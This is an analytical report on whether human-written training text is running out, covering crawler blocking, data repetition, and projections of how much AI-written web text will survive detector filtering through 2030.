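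The forecasters had assumed that about half of all good text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later research found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, which raised their estimate of the high-quality stock fivefold. Evidence that models can usefully train on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. Most of the additional text was already on the web, and developers had learned how to use it. The 2024 paper calls the gains from data selection "modest", but this understates them, since data selection raised the paper's own estimate fivefold.

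*Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported that a Stanford study repeated the old 2024 date in April 2024, after it had been revised, although the study's leader expected no real shortage until at least the end of the decade. Elon Musk and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever have since said that human data is exhausted or has peaked, but OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this.

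### Training sets since 2024

Tramel (2026) keeps a table of the training sets that developers of downloadable models have disclosed. The table ends in February 2026, so the last row below comes from *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a later model.

| Model | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | about 40 trillion, including images |
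| Qwen3 | Spring 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 25 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion, including images |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, they would have reached 36 trillion a year later, the size of Qwen3's, and 86 trillion by April 2026, more than twice the size of any in the table. Either growth has slowed or the largest training sets now belong to companies that don't disclose them. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that figure is doubtful because it lists only 23 trillion for a sibling model released on the same day.

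Compute can also help estimate how many tokens the undisclosed models were trained on. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the formula above, a compute-optimal model trained with that much compute would use about 41 trillion tokens.

The disclosed totals also include machine-generated text. The American company Arcee trained its model Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of which were synthetic.

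Forty trillion tokens is about 13% of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. If training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year from April 2025, they would reach the size of the full stock in mid-2027. At 1.5-fold a year, they would reach it in 2030. The growth rate affects this date more than the size of the stock does. At 2.4-fold a year, a stock half as large would run out only about ten months sooner.

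Newer projections have not changed the expected date much. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, estimates that training data has recently grown 2.7-fold a year but warns that this rate could change considerably. It concludes that human-written text might run out by 2030, but training data as a whole will not, because developers can add AI-generated text, images and video. Stanford's AI Index Report for 2026 still gives a range of 2026 to 2032 for when the text will run out, according to Data Stewards.

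### Training on the same text again

Researchers understand fairly well how far repeating text can stretch the supply for small models. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

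They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text can replace. If a model reads *U* distinct tokens and then repeats them *R* times, the text is worth

*U* + *U* × 15 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15))

fresh tokens. Each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

| Passes over the text | Worth in passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

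Training a model on the same text four times is nearly as good as training it once on four times as much text, but the benefit of further passes falls quickly after about 16. The fivefold limit that Villalobos and colleagues used corresponds to about six passes.

The formula also shows how a shortage of text weakens the case for strict filtering. Suppose a developer has only the pre-2023 pool and must choose between the strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline (3.8 trillion tokens) and the more loosely filtered RefinedWeb version (24 trillion).

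| Length of training | Worth of the strict version | Worth of the looser version |
|---|---|---|
| 36 trillion tokens | 28 trillion fresh tokens | 36 trillion fresh tokens |
| 100 trillion tokens | 50 trillion fresh tokens | 93 trillion fresh tokens |

The strict version contains better text. Its compute multiplier over the looser rules was about 2.6, which is equivalent to about 1.6 times as much text, because the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute. After adjusting for quality, the strict version provides more than the looser one for the shorter run (45 trillion against 36 trillion) but less for the longer run (80 trillion against 93 trillion). The break-even point is uncertain because the looser version contains many near-copies and the multiplier comes from much smaller models. But longer training runs will push developers towards looser filters even if filters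 keep improving.

Muennighoff and colleagues similarly recommend that developers short of text reserve filtering for noisy datasets. They also found that Python code could replace up to half of the ordinary text without harming performance on language tasks. Doubling a dataset with code and training on it four times would therefore give eight times as many useful training tokens.

Better training methods can help models learn more from the same text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Strong weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling a model's parameters towards zero, cut the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. Adding training on copies of the text with random words hidden helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. *Pre-training under infinite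 compute* (2025) combined strong regularisation, larger models and groups of separately trained models to match its baseline with about a fifth of the data.

These experiments used at most a few hundred million tokens, roughly a hundred thousand times fewer than are used to train production models. Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of distinct text hurts larger models more, so repetition may help frontier models less.

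### The closing of the data commons

Epoch AI's stock includes pages that a search engine can find, whether or not their owners let AI developers collect them. By April 2024, site owners had barred AI developers from collecting 5% to 7% of the tokens in the three training datasets that Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). Among the roughly 4,000 largest sites, the restricted share had risen from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.

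A site counted as closed if it blocked any one of seven organisations, so these figures overstate the loss for most developers. Among the largest sites in the C4 dataset, sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of tokens. The figure was 13.3% for sites that blocked Common Crawl, 9.8% for those that blocked Google's AI crawler and 1.0% for those that blocked Google's search crawler. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of all tokens in C4, but most automatic crawlers ignore such terms.

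Site owners have an economic reason to block AI crawlers. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler collected about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, according to Cloudflare data in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). OpenAI's crawler collected 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

Much of the blocking began soon after it became possible. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) found that, of 93 frequently cited sites blocking OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, in November 2026, between 58% and 60% had started within 120 days of the option appearing in August 2023. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites another study that found blocking surged early and then grew more slowly, while a small but growing number of sites invited AI crawlers. By August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked GPTBot and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl, according to *Web Crawler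 Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. About 4% blocked even Google's search crawler.

Counts of robots.txt files leave out other kinds of blocks. Cloudflare, which carries more than 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. These blocks are harder to get past than robots.txt, which a crawler can ignore.

Blocking mostly affects new pages, because archives keep the old ones. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a dataset built from Common Crawl's archive and found that 353,000 robots.txt files from the dataset's sources name Common Crawl's crawler. The researchers suspect that the owners opted out after Common Crawl had already copied their pages.

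### Closing sources and filling pages

Some kinds of sites block crawlers much more than others. Among the largest sites that Longpre and colleagues studied, nearly 45% of news text was closed to crawlers by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. About 75% of the publishers in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, but fewer than 10% of top retailers blocked AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) followed news sites until May 2025 and found that reputable ones kept adding restrictions, while misinformation sites hardly reacted. Reliable news is therefore underrepresented in the text collected by crawlers that obey robots.txt.

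News sites' access restrictions have probably put more human writing out of reach of compliant crawlers than AI has replaced. The 2025 audit of American newspapers found AI use in only about 9% of articles.

On the web as a whole, AI writing has reduced the human-written share more than blocking has. The estimate that 24% of pages are AI-written comes from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt and so already excludes blocked pages. If blocking had removed 10% of human-written pages and no AI-written ones, the AI-written share would have been about 22% without blocking, so blocking would account for only about two of the 24 percentage points.

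The closed share of the largest sites rose by at least 17 percentage points in the year to April 2024, faster than the AI-written share of the web has ever risen. Blocking then slowed, but the AI-written share is still rising by about eight points a year. In 2023 and 2024, the best human sources closed faster than the web filled with AI text, but now the web is probably filling faster than those sources are closing.

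Closure barely changes the date when text runs out. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, losing 7% of the stock brings that date forward by about a month. Closure matters more because it removes recent, carefully checked reporting.

### Who can pay for access

Large developers can regain access to some of this text by paying for it. Fortune (2024) reported that AI companies were paying for text from Reddit and news organisations by June 2024. But the volumes are small. A newspaper that publishes 150 articles a day, averaging 800 words each, produces about 58 million tokens a year. Twenty years of archives from a thousand such newspapers would total about 1.2 trillion tokens, or 3% of the largest disclosed training set.

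Commissioning new writing would cost far more. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

Paid crawling could give crawlers access to sites too small to negotiate a licence. In 2025, Cloudflare began testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page. At an assumed tenth of a cent per page, a monthly crawl of 2.1 billion pages would cost about $25 million a year. A leading AI company could easily pay that, but a nonprofit such as Common Crawl probably could not.

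Many smaller developers depend on corpora that others have built from Common Crawl. About 70% of Motif 3's training text came from datasets that NVIDIA had released, several of them based on Common Crawl. When a site blocks Common Crawl, future versions of these datasets lose the site's new pages. A large company can license the site's text separately but usually can't redistribute it, so licensing partly offsets the loss for the largest developers and does little for others.

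Licensing cannot make up for text that people no longer write. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, is the clearest example of a drop in public writing. It has received far fewer new questions since ChatGPT's release, although the decline began earlier. One of Epoch AI's models of the stock of human-written text assumes that each internet user keeps producing the same amount. If people contributed less, the stock would barely change, because it took decades to build up, but there would be fewer public answers about newly released software.

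People now ask chatbots some of those questions instead. The companies that run them can see what people ask, which answers fail and sometimes how the user fixed the problem. They can train on these conversations if their terms allow it, but competitors and open projects have no access to them.

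## What the trends imply when combined, and by when

About 24% of the crawl was AI-written in August 2026, and the best open detector missed roughly 28% of AI-written English text. How much AI-written text reaches training data in 2030 depends mainly on how fast those two figures change.

### Three paths for the AI-written share

Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share rose by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026. The simplest projection, a straight line, takes it from 23.6% to 50% in 3.3 years, or by late 2029.

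New technologies often spread along an S-curve instead, slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near saturation. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount every year. The share rose from about 10.9% to 23.6% in 1.56 years, which took the log odds from −2.10 to −1.17, a rise of 0.59 a year. At that rate, the crawl's share would reach one half, where the log odds are zero, two years after the last measurement, in August 2028.

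AI's share of the crawl could also level off. If its share of new pages has stopped rising at 40%, its share of the whole crawl will rise towards 40% as new pages replace old ones, but never pass it. The assumed 40% is a little below the half that Graphite found for new English articles, because AI writing is rarer in other languages. To match the rise since January 2025, the gap between the crawl's AI share and 40% must shrink by about 31% a year.

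| Path | August 2027 | August 2028 | August 2030 | Reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 29% | 32% | 36% | Never |
| Straight line | 32% | 40% | 56% | Late 2029 |
| Logistic | 36% | 50% | 77% | August 2028 |

Pew Research Center's counts fit the logistic path. The flagged share of .com pages rose from 5.5% to 9.4% in a year, or 0.58 in log odds, which is almost the path's rate but from a much lower level. Pew used the same detector, so its counts only weakly confirm the path. A crawl that started at Pew's 10% and grew at the logistic rate would not reach half until spring 2030.

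The recent acceleration is open to doubt because part of it comes from bilingual pages, on which the main detector made by far the most mistakes. Growth on these pages rose from 2.7 points per year before January 2025 to 9.2 points per year afterwards. They make up a quarter of the sample, so they account for about 1.6 of the 3.6 points by which overall growth sped up. The statistical model corrects for the detector's mistakes, but a modest error in the correction would change the trend.

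Publication of AI-generated articles may plateau, because publishers will make less money from adding more if readers seldom find them. According to Axios, Graphite found in 2025 that only 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search were AI-generated, as were only 18% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited.

The straight line seems the best single guess. A reasonable forecast is a 25% chance that the crawl reaches half by the end of 2028 and a 55% chance by the end of 2030.

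### How fast detection has to improve

To keep the AI-written share of filtered text steady, the miss rate has to fall as fast as the odds rise. That means a fall of about 45% a year on the logistic path, about 30% a year until 2030 on the straight line, and about 14% a year on the plateau.

Benchmark results have beaten all three. Yuan and colleagues' comparison of three model generations implies that the miss rate roughly halved each year. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, the error rate, which counts both missed AI text and wrongly flagged human text, fell by around 60% a year between 2024 and 2026.

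The detectors that a developer could practically run on a whole crawl have a poorer record. On RAID, a benchmark of text mostly from 2023-era models, Binoculars (2024) caught 72.7% of the AI-generated English text and the open version of Pangram (2026) caught 72.0%, so the miss rate on fully generated text did not improve in two years. The newer detector does run three times as fast, and it flagged 94% of a set of essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model, compared with 34% for Binoculars.

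Benchmark scores also poorly predict how much AI text a filter will catch on the web. The open Pangram's sensitivity to English AI text ranged from 66% to 100% across benchmarks it had not trained on, and nobody knows which of these benchmarks the web most resembles. Its false positives on real pages cluster within sites, which suggests that page templates trigger many of them. False positives are also several times as common on real pages as on benchmark text, so a developer who wants to keep them to 1% has to set a stricter threshold and will miss more AI text than the benchmark indicated.

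Running two cheap detectors, Binoculars and the open Pangram, still misses about 13% of the RAID texts. The figure would be only 7.6% if their misses were independent, but the misses overlap (the correlation is 0.27). On recent web pages, most of the gain from running both disappears because Binoculars flags so few of the pages that Pangram does.

### What would be left after filtering

The projections assume a developer starts with the open Pangram detector's English error rates, a 28% miss rate and a 4.5% false positive rate. By the residual-share formula, the text left after filtering the August 2026 crawl would be 8% AI-written. This estimate is optimistic because the crawl covers all languages and the detector is much weaker outside English. The miss rate then halves every year in the "fast" projection, falls by 20% a year in the "slow" one, and stays at 28% in the "stalled" one.

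| AI-written share of the crawl | Detection | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Fast | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Plateau | Slow | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| Plateau | Stalled | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| Straight line | Fast | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| Straight line | Slow | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| Straight line | Stalled | 12% | 16% | 27% |
| Logistic | Fast | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Logistic | Slow | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| Logistic | Stalled | 14% | 23% | 49% |

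*Each figure is for August of the year shown.*

The filtered crawl gets cleaner on every path the web might take if detection improves quickly, and worse on all of them if detection stalls. Slow improvement in detection is enough only if the web reaches a plateau.

The speed of progress in detection therefore matters most by 2030. Going from fast to stalled progress multiplies the residual odds by 16, while going from the plateau to the logistic path multiplies them by about 6. For 2027, the largest uncertainty is today's AI-written share. Starting from 10% instead of 24% would divide the residual odds by almost three, a larger reduction than even fast progress in detection would bring in a year. Lowering the false positive rate from 4.5% to 1% would change the odds by only 4%.

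Most of these shares would be tolerable if AI-written pages were only less useful for training than human-written ones. If an AI-written page is half as useful, a residual share of 13% reduces a corpus's value by about 6.5%, and even a share of 49% reduces it by only about a quarter. Pages that models learn false things from could do more harm than that at any of these shares.

### Setting the dates side by side

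| Milestone | Early | Central | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the crawl is AI-written | August 2028 | Late 2029 | Never |
| Demand for text reaches the human-written stock | 2026 | 2028 | 2032 |
| Training runs reach 10³⁰ FLOP, where unfiltered text may win | Spring 2030 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2036 |

In the theory of mixed training, old errors fade more slowly than sampling noise once more than half of each new batch is machine-made. English-only pages reach that level first, in October 2027 if growth is logistic and in spring 2028 if it is linear. But the threshold applies to the data developers train on, and filtering delays the date when that data reaches it. Even if detection stops improving, the filtered crawl stays below half until about September 2030 on the logistic path and spring 2033 on the linear one. If a developer adds only newly published English pages, the machine-made share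 may already be near half before filtering. A detector that misses 28% of machine-made pages would cut that share to about 23%.

Developers will probably run short of training text before half of the web crawl is AI-written, so they will be less able to discard doubtful pages as those pages become more common.

Enough compute might eventually make filtering unnecessary, but Mohri and colleagues estimated the threshold for this, 10³⁰ FLOP, from pages collected before 2023. If the AI-written share of the raw crawl keeps rising linearly, it would exceed half by spring 2030. Nobody has shown that large models tolerate that mixture as well as they tolerate scrambled words. The years from about 2028 to 2032 therefore look hardest, because text would be scarce, the AI-written share would be near half, and there would be too little compute to do without filters.

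### Different answers for different developers

Frontier laboratories can probably filter web data faster than it degrades through 2030. A laboratory can use an expensive model to label a sample of every crawl and to check the few pages that pass its other filters. If it matched the 13% miss rate of the commercial Pangram 4 and cut that rate by 45% a year, its residual share would stay near 4% even on the logistic path. It can also rely on old archives, licensed text and reinforcement learning for most of what a model needs.

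The laboratory's weak point is recent knowledge. If AI writes half of this year's pages and the filter misses 13% of those, 12% of the pages left after filtering will be AI-written. If AI's share of new pages rose to 80% and detection did not improve, that figure would be 34%.

Someone building an open corpus has less money, but can dilute AI text with old crawls. If they extend an English corpus like the one behind *Olmo 3* with a dozen equally large crawls a year, and AI's share of English pages follows the straight line, the AI-written share of the whole collection before deduplication and filtering rises from about 5% now to 19% in August 2030. A filter that stopped improving would leave about 6%, up from under 2% today. Updating the filter would slow that rise, and favouring sites with less AI text, such as .edu sites, would leave less to remove. AI's share of .edu pages rose from 2.1%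 in early 2024 to 6.1% in August 2026. It would not reach today's overall 24% until early 2030 on a logistic path, or about 2037 on a straight line.

Open-weight models can supply labels for a small filter, though the choice of model matters. In the 860-document test by Desai and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B correctly classified the prose of 99.6% of fully human documents and 89.5% of fully AI-generated ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did equally well on the AI-generated documents but mislabelled 14% of the human ones.

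The outlook is worst for languages with little text online. Pages with no English are less often AI-written (17%) than English-only pages, but the open Pangram detector catches only 36% of AI text in the languages tested. About 11.5% of what remains after filtering is therefore AI-written, close to the 12% for English-only pages, where the share before filtering is nearly twice as high. If detection does not improve, the share remaining on non-English pages after filtering reaches 27% by August 2030 under a linear trend and 42% under a logistic one.

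Even these figures may be too optimistic for smaller languages. The multilingual benchmark includes Chinese, German, Russian and Italian but leaves out French, Spanish and Japanese, as well as smaller languages such as Welsh and Yoruba. Visokay and colleagues also tested a detector with 355 million parameters, about the size one would want for filtering a whole crawl, and it caught 0.5% of the non-English AI text. Languages with small archives have little old text to fall back on, so degradation is most likely to outpace filtering in these languages before 2030.

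### The record of earlier forecasts

The best-known forecast about AI's share of the web is that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. News stories, including one by Axios, attribute it to Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol's 2022 report on deepfakes, *Facing reality?*, contains the figure, but Europol did not calculate it. The report credits it to "experts" and cites *Deepfakes*, a 2020 book by the political consultant Nina Schick.

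Schick gave a narrower version in April 2021, telling Wiblin and Harris (2021) in the interview *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* that some unnamed experts expected up to 90% of audiovisual content online to be synthetic by the end of the decade. Schick called this a "punchy stat". Riva Media's *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, a promotional biography, gives the book's forecast as over 90% of online content by 2030. It is unclear where Europol's date of 2026 came from. The forecast's date seems to have moved from 2030 to 2026 as it was repeated, and some versions seem to have dropped the restriction to sound and video.

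Schick also made bolder forecasts. In February 2021, Schick predicted that within five to seven years it would become increasingly evident that all content was wholly or partly AI-generated (Schaefer, *The hope and peril of synthetic content*, 2021). By January 2023, Schick thought 90% of online content might be AI-generated by 2025 (PetaPixel, *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025*, 2023).

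Victor Riparbelli, who runs the AI video company Synthesia, had made a higher forecast. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* (2025), he recalls predicting around 2020 that the figure would be 95% by 2025, and he still expects it to get close to that in the coming years. Schick has advised Synthesia, so the two forecasters may have influenced each other.

| Forecast | Due | Result for web text |
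|---|---|---|
| Riparbelli, about 2020: 95% | 2025 | Far too high |
| Schick, April 2021, citing experts: up to 90% of audiovisual content | End of the decade | Not due, and not about text |
| Europol, 2022, citing Schick: as much as 90% | 2026 | Far too high |
| Schick, January 2023: perhaps 90% | 2025 | Far too high |

The best estimates for 2026 are 24% of all pages and about half of new English articles. Even on the logistic path, the crawl would not reach 90% until spring 2032. Nobody can check the claims about all "content", because nobody has measured text, images, sound and video together. The Norwegian fact-checker Faktisk rated the Europol claim "not verifiable" in May 2024, according to CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact-checks.

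A likely reason these forecasts missed is that they used how quickly people could make AI content to predict how quickly it would replace everything already online. But old pages stay up, and many publishers did not want to automate.

Public forecasting questions add little. In Metaculus' *What will the largest Common Crawl be, in TiB, by 2032?* (2022), 12 forecasters gave a median of about 1,090 tebibytes, but the size of the crawl doesn't show who wrote it. Manifold Markets' *By 2025 end, will it be generally agreed upon that LLM produced text/code > human text/code for training LLMs?* is closer to the question of training value, but its terms were ambiguous. One participant would have bet no if a model had to write the text from scratch, and probably yes if it only had to clean up or summarise human writing.

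### What would change the forecast

The most useful measurement, and a fairly cheap one, would be to collect several thousand recent English pages from authors who can show that they wrote without AI, then count how many the open Pangram flags. If the false positive rate had risen from 4.5% to 10% since January 2025, the simple correction for detector error would lower AI's estimated current share of English-only pages from 33% to about 27%. Estimated growth since then would fall from 10.8 to about 7 points a year, barely above the 6.7 points a year of the previous two years.

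| Observation | Threshold | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate on recent human-written English pages | Above 10% | Most of the recent acceleration was an error |
| AI-written share of the August 2027 crawl, by the same method | Above 35% | The logistic path becomes the best guess |
| The same share | Below 30% | The plateau becomes the best guess |
| AI's share of new English articles | Above 60% for two quarters running | The plateau scenario fails |
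| A crawl-scale filter's miss rate on text from models under six months old | Below 15% by August 2027 | Open corpora can expect fast detection |
| The same miss rate | Still above 25% in August 2027 | Open corpora should expect stalled detection |
| Detection in languages that current benchmarks omit | Above 80%, with 1% false positives on real pages | Smaller languages no longer need a separate, gloomier forecast |
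| Training value of an AI-written page relative to a matched human-written one | Below zero | Even a small residual share does active harm |
| The same value | Above 0.9 | A 10% residual share costs less than 1%, so the contest hardly matters |
| Largest pretraining run | Above 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027 | Compute is on course for the 2030 date, though someone must still test unfiltered text on recent pages |
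| Share of the million most popular sites that block Common Crawl | Above 20%, from 9.5% in 2025 | Loss of access becomes a bigger problem for open corpora than detection |
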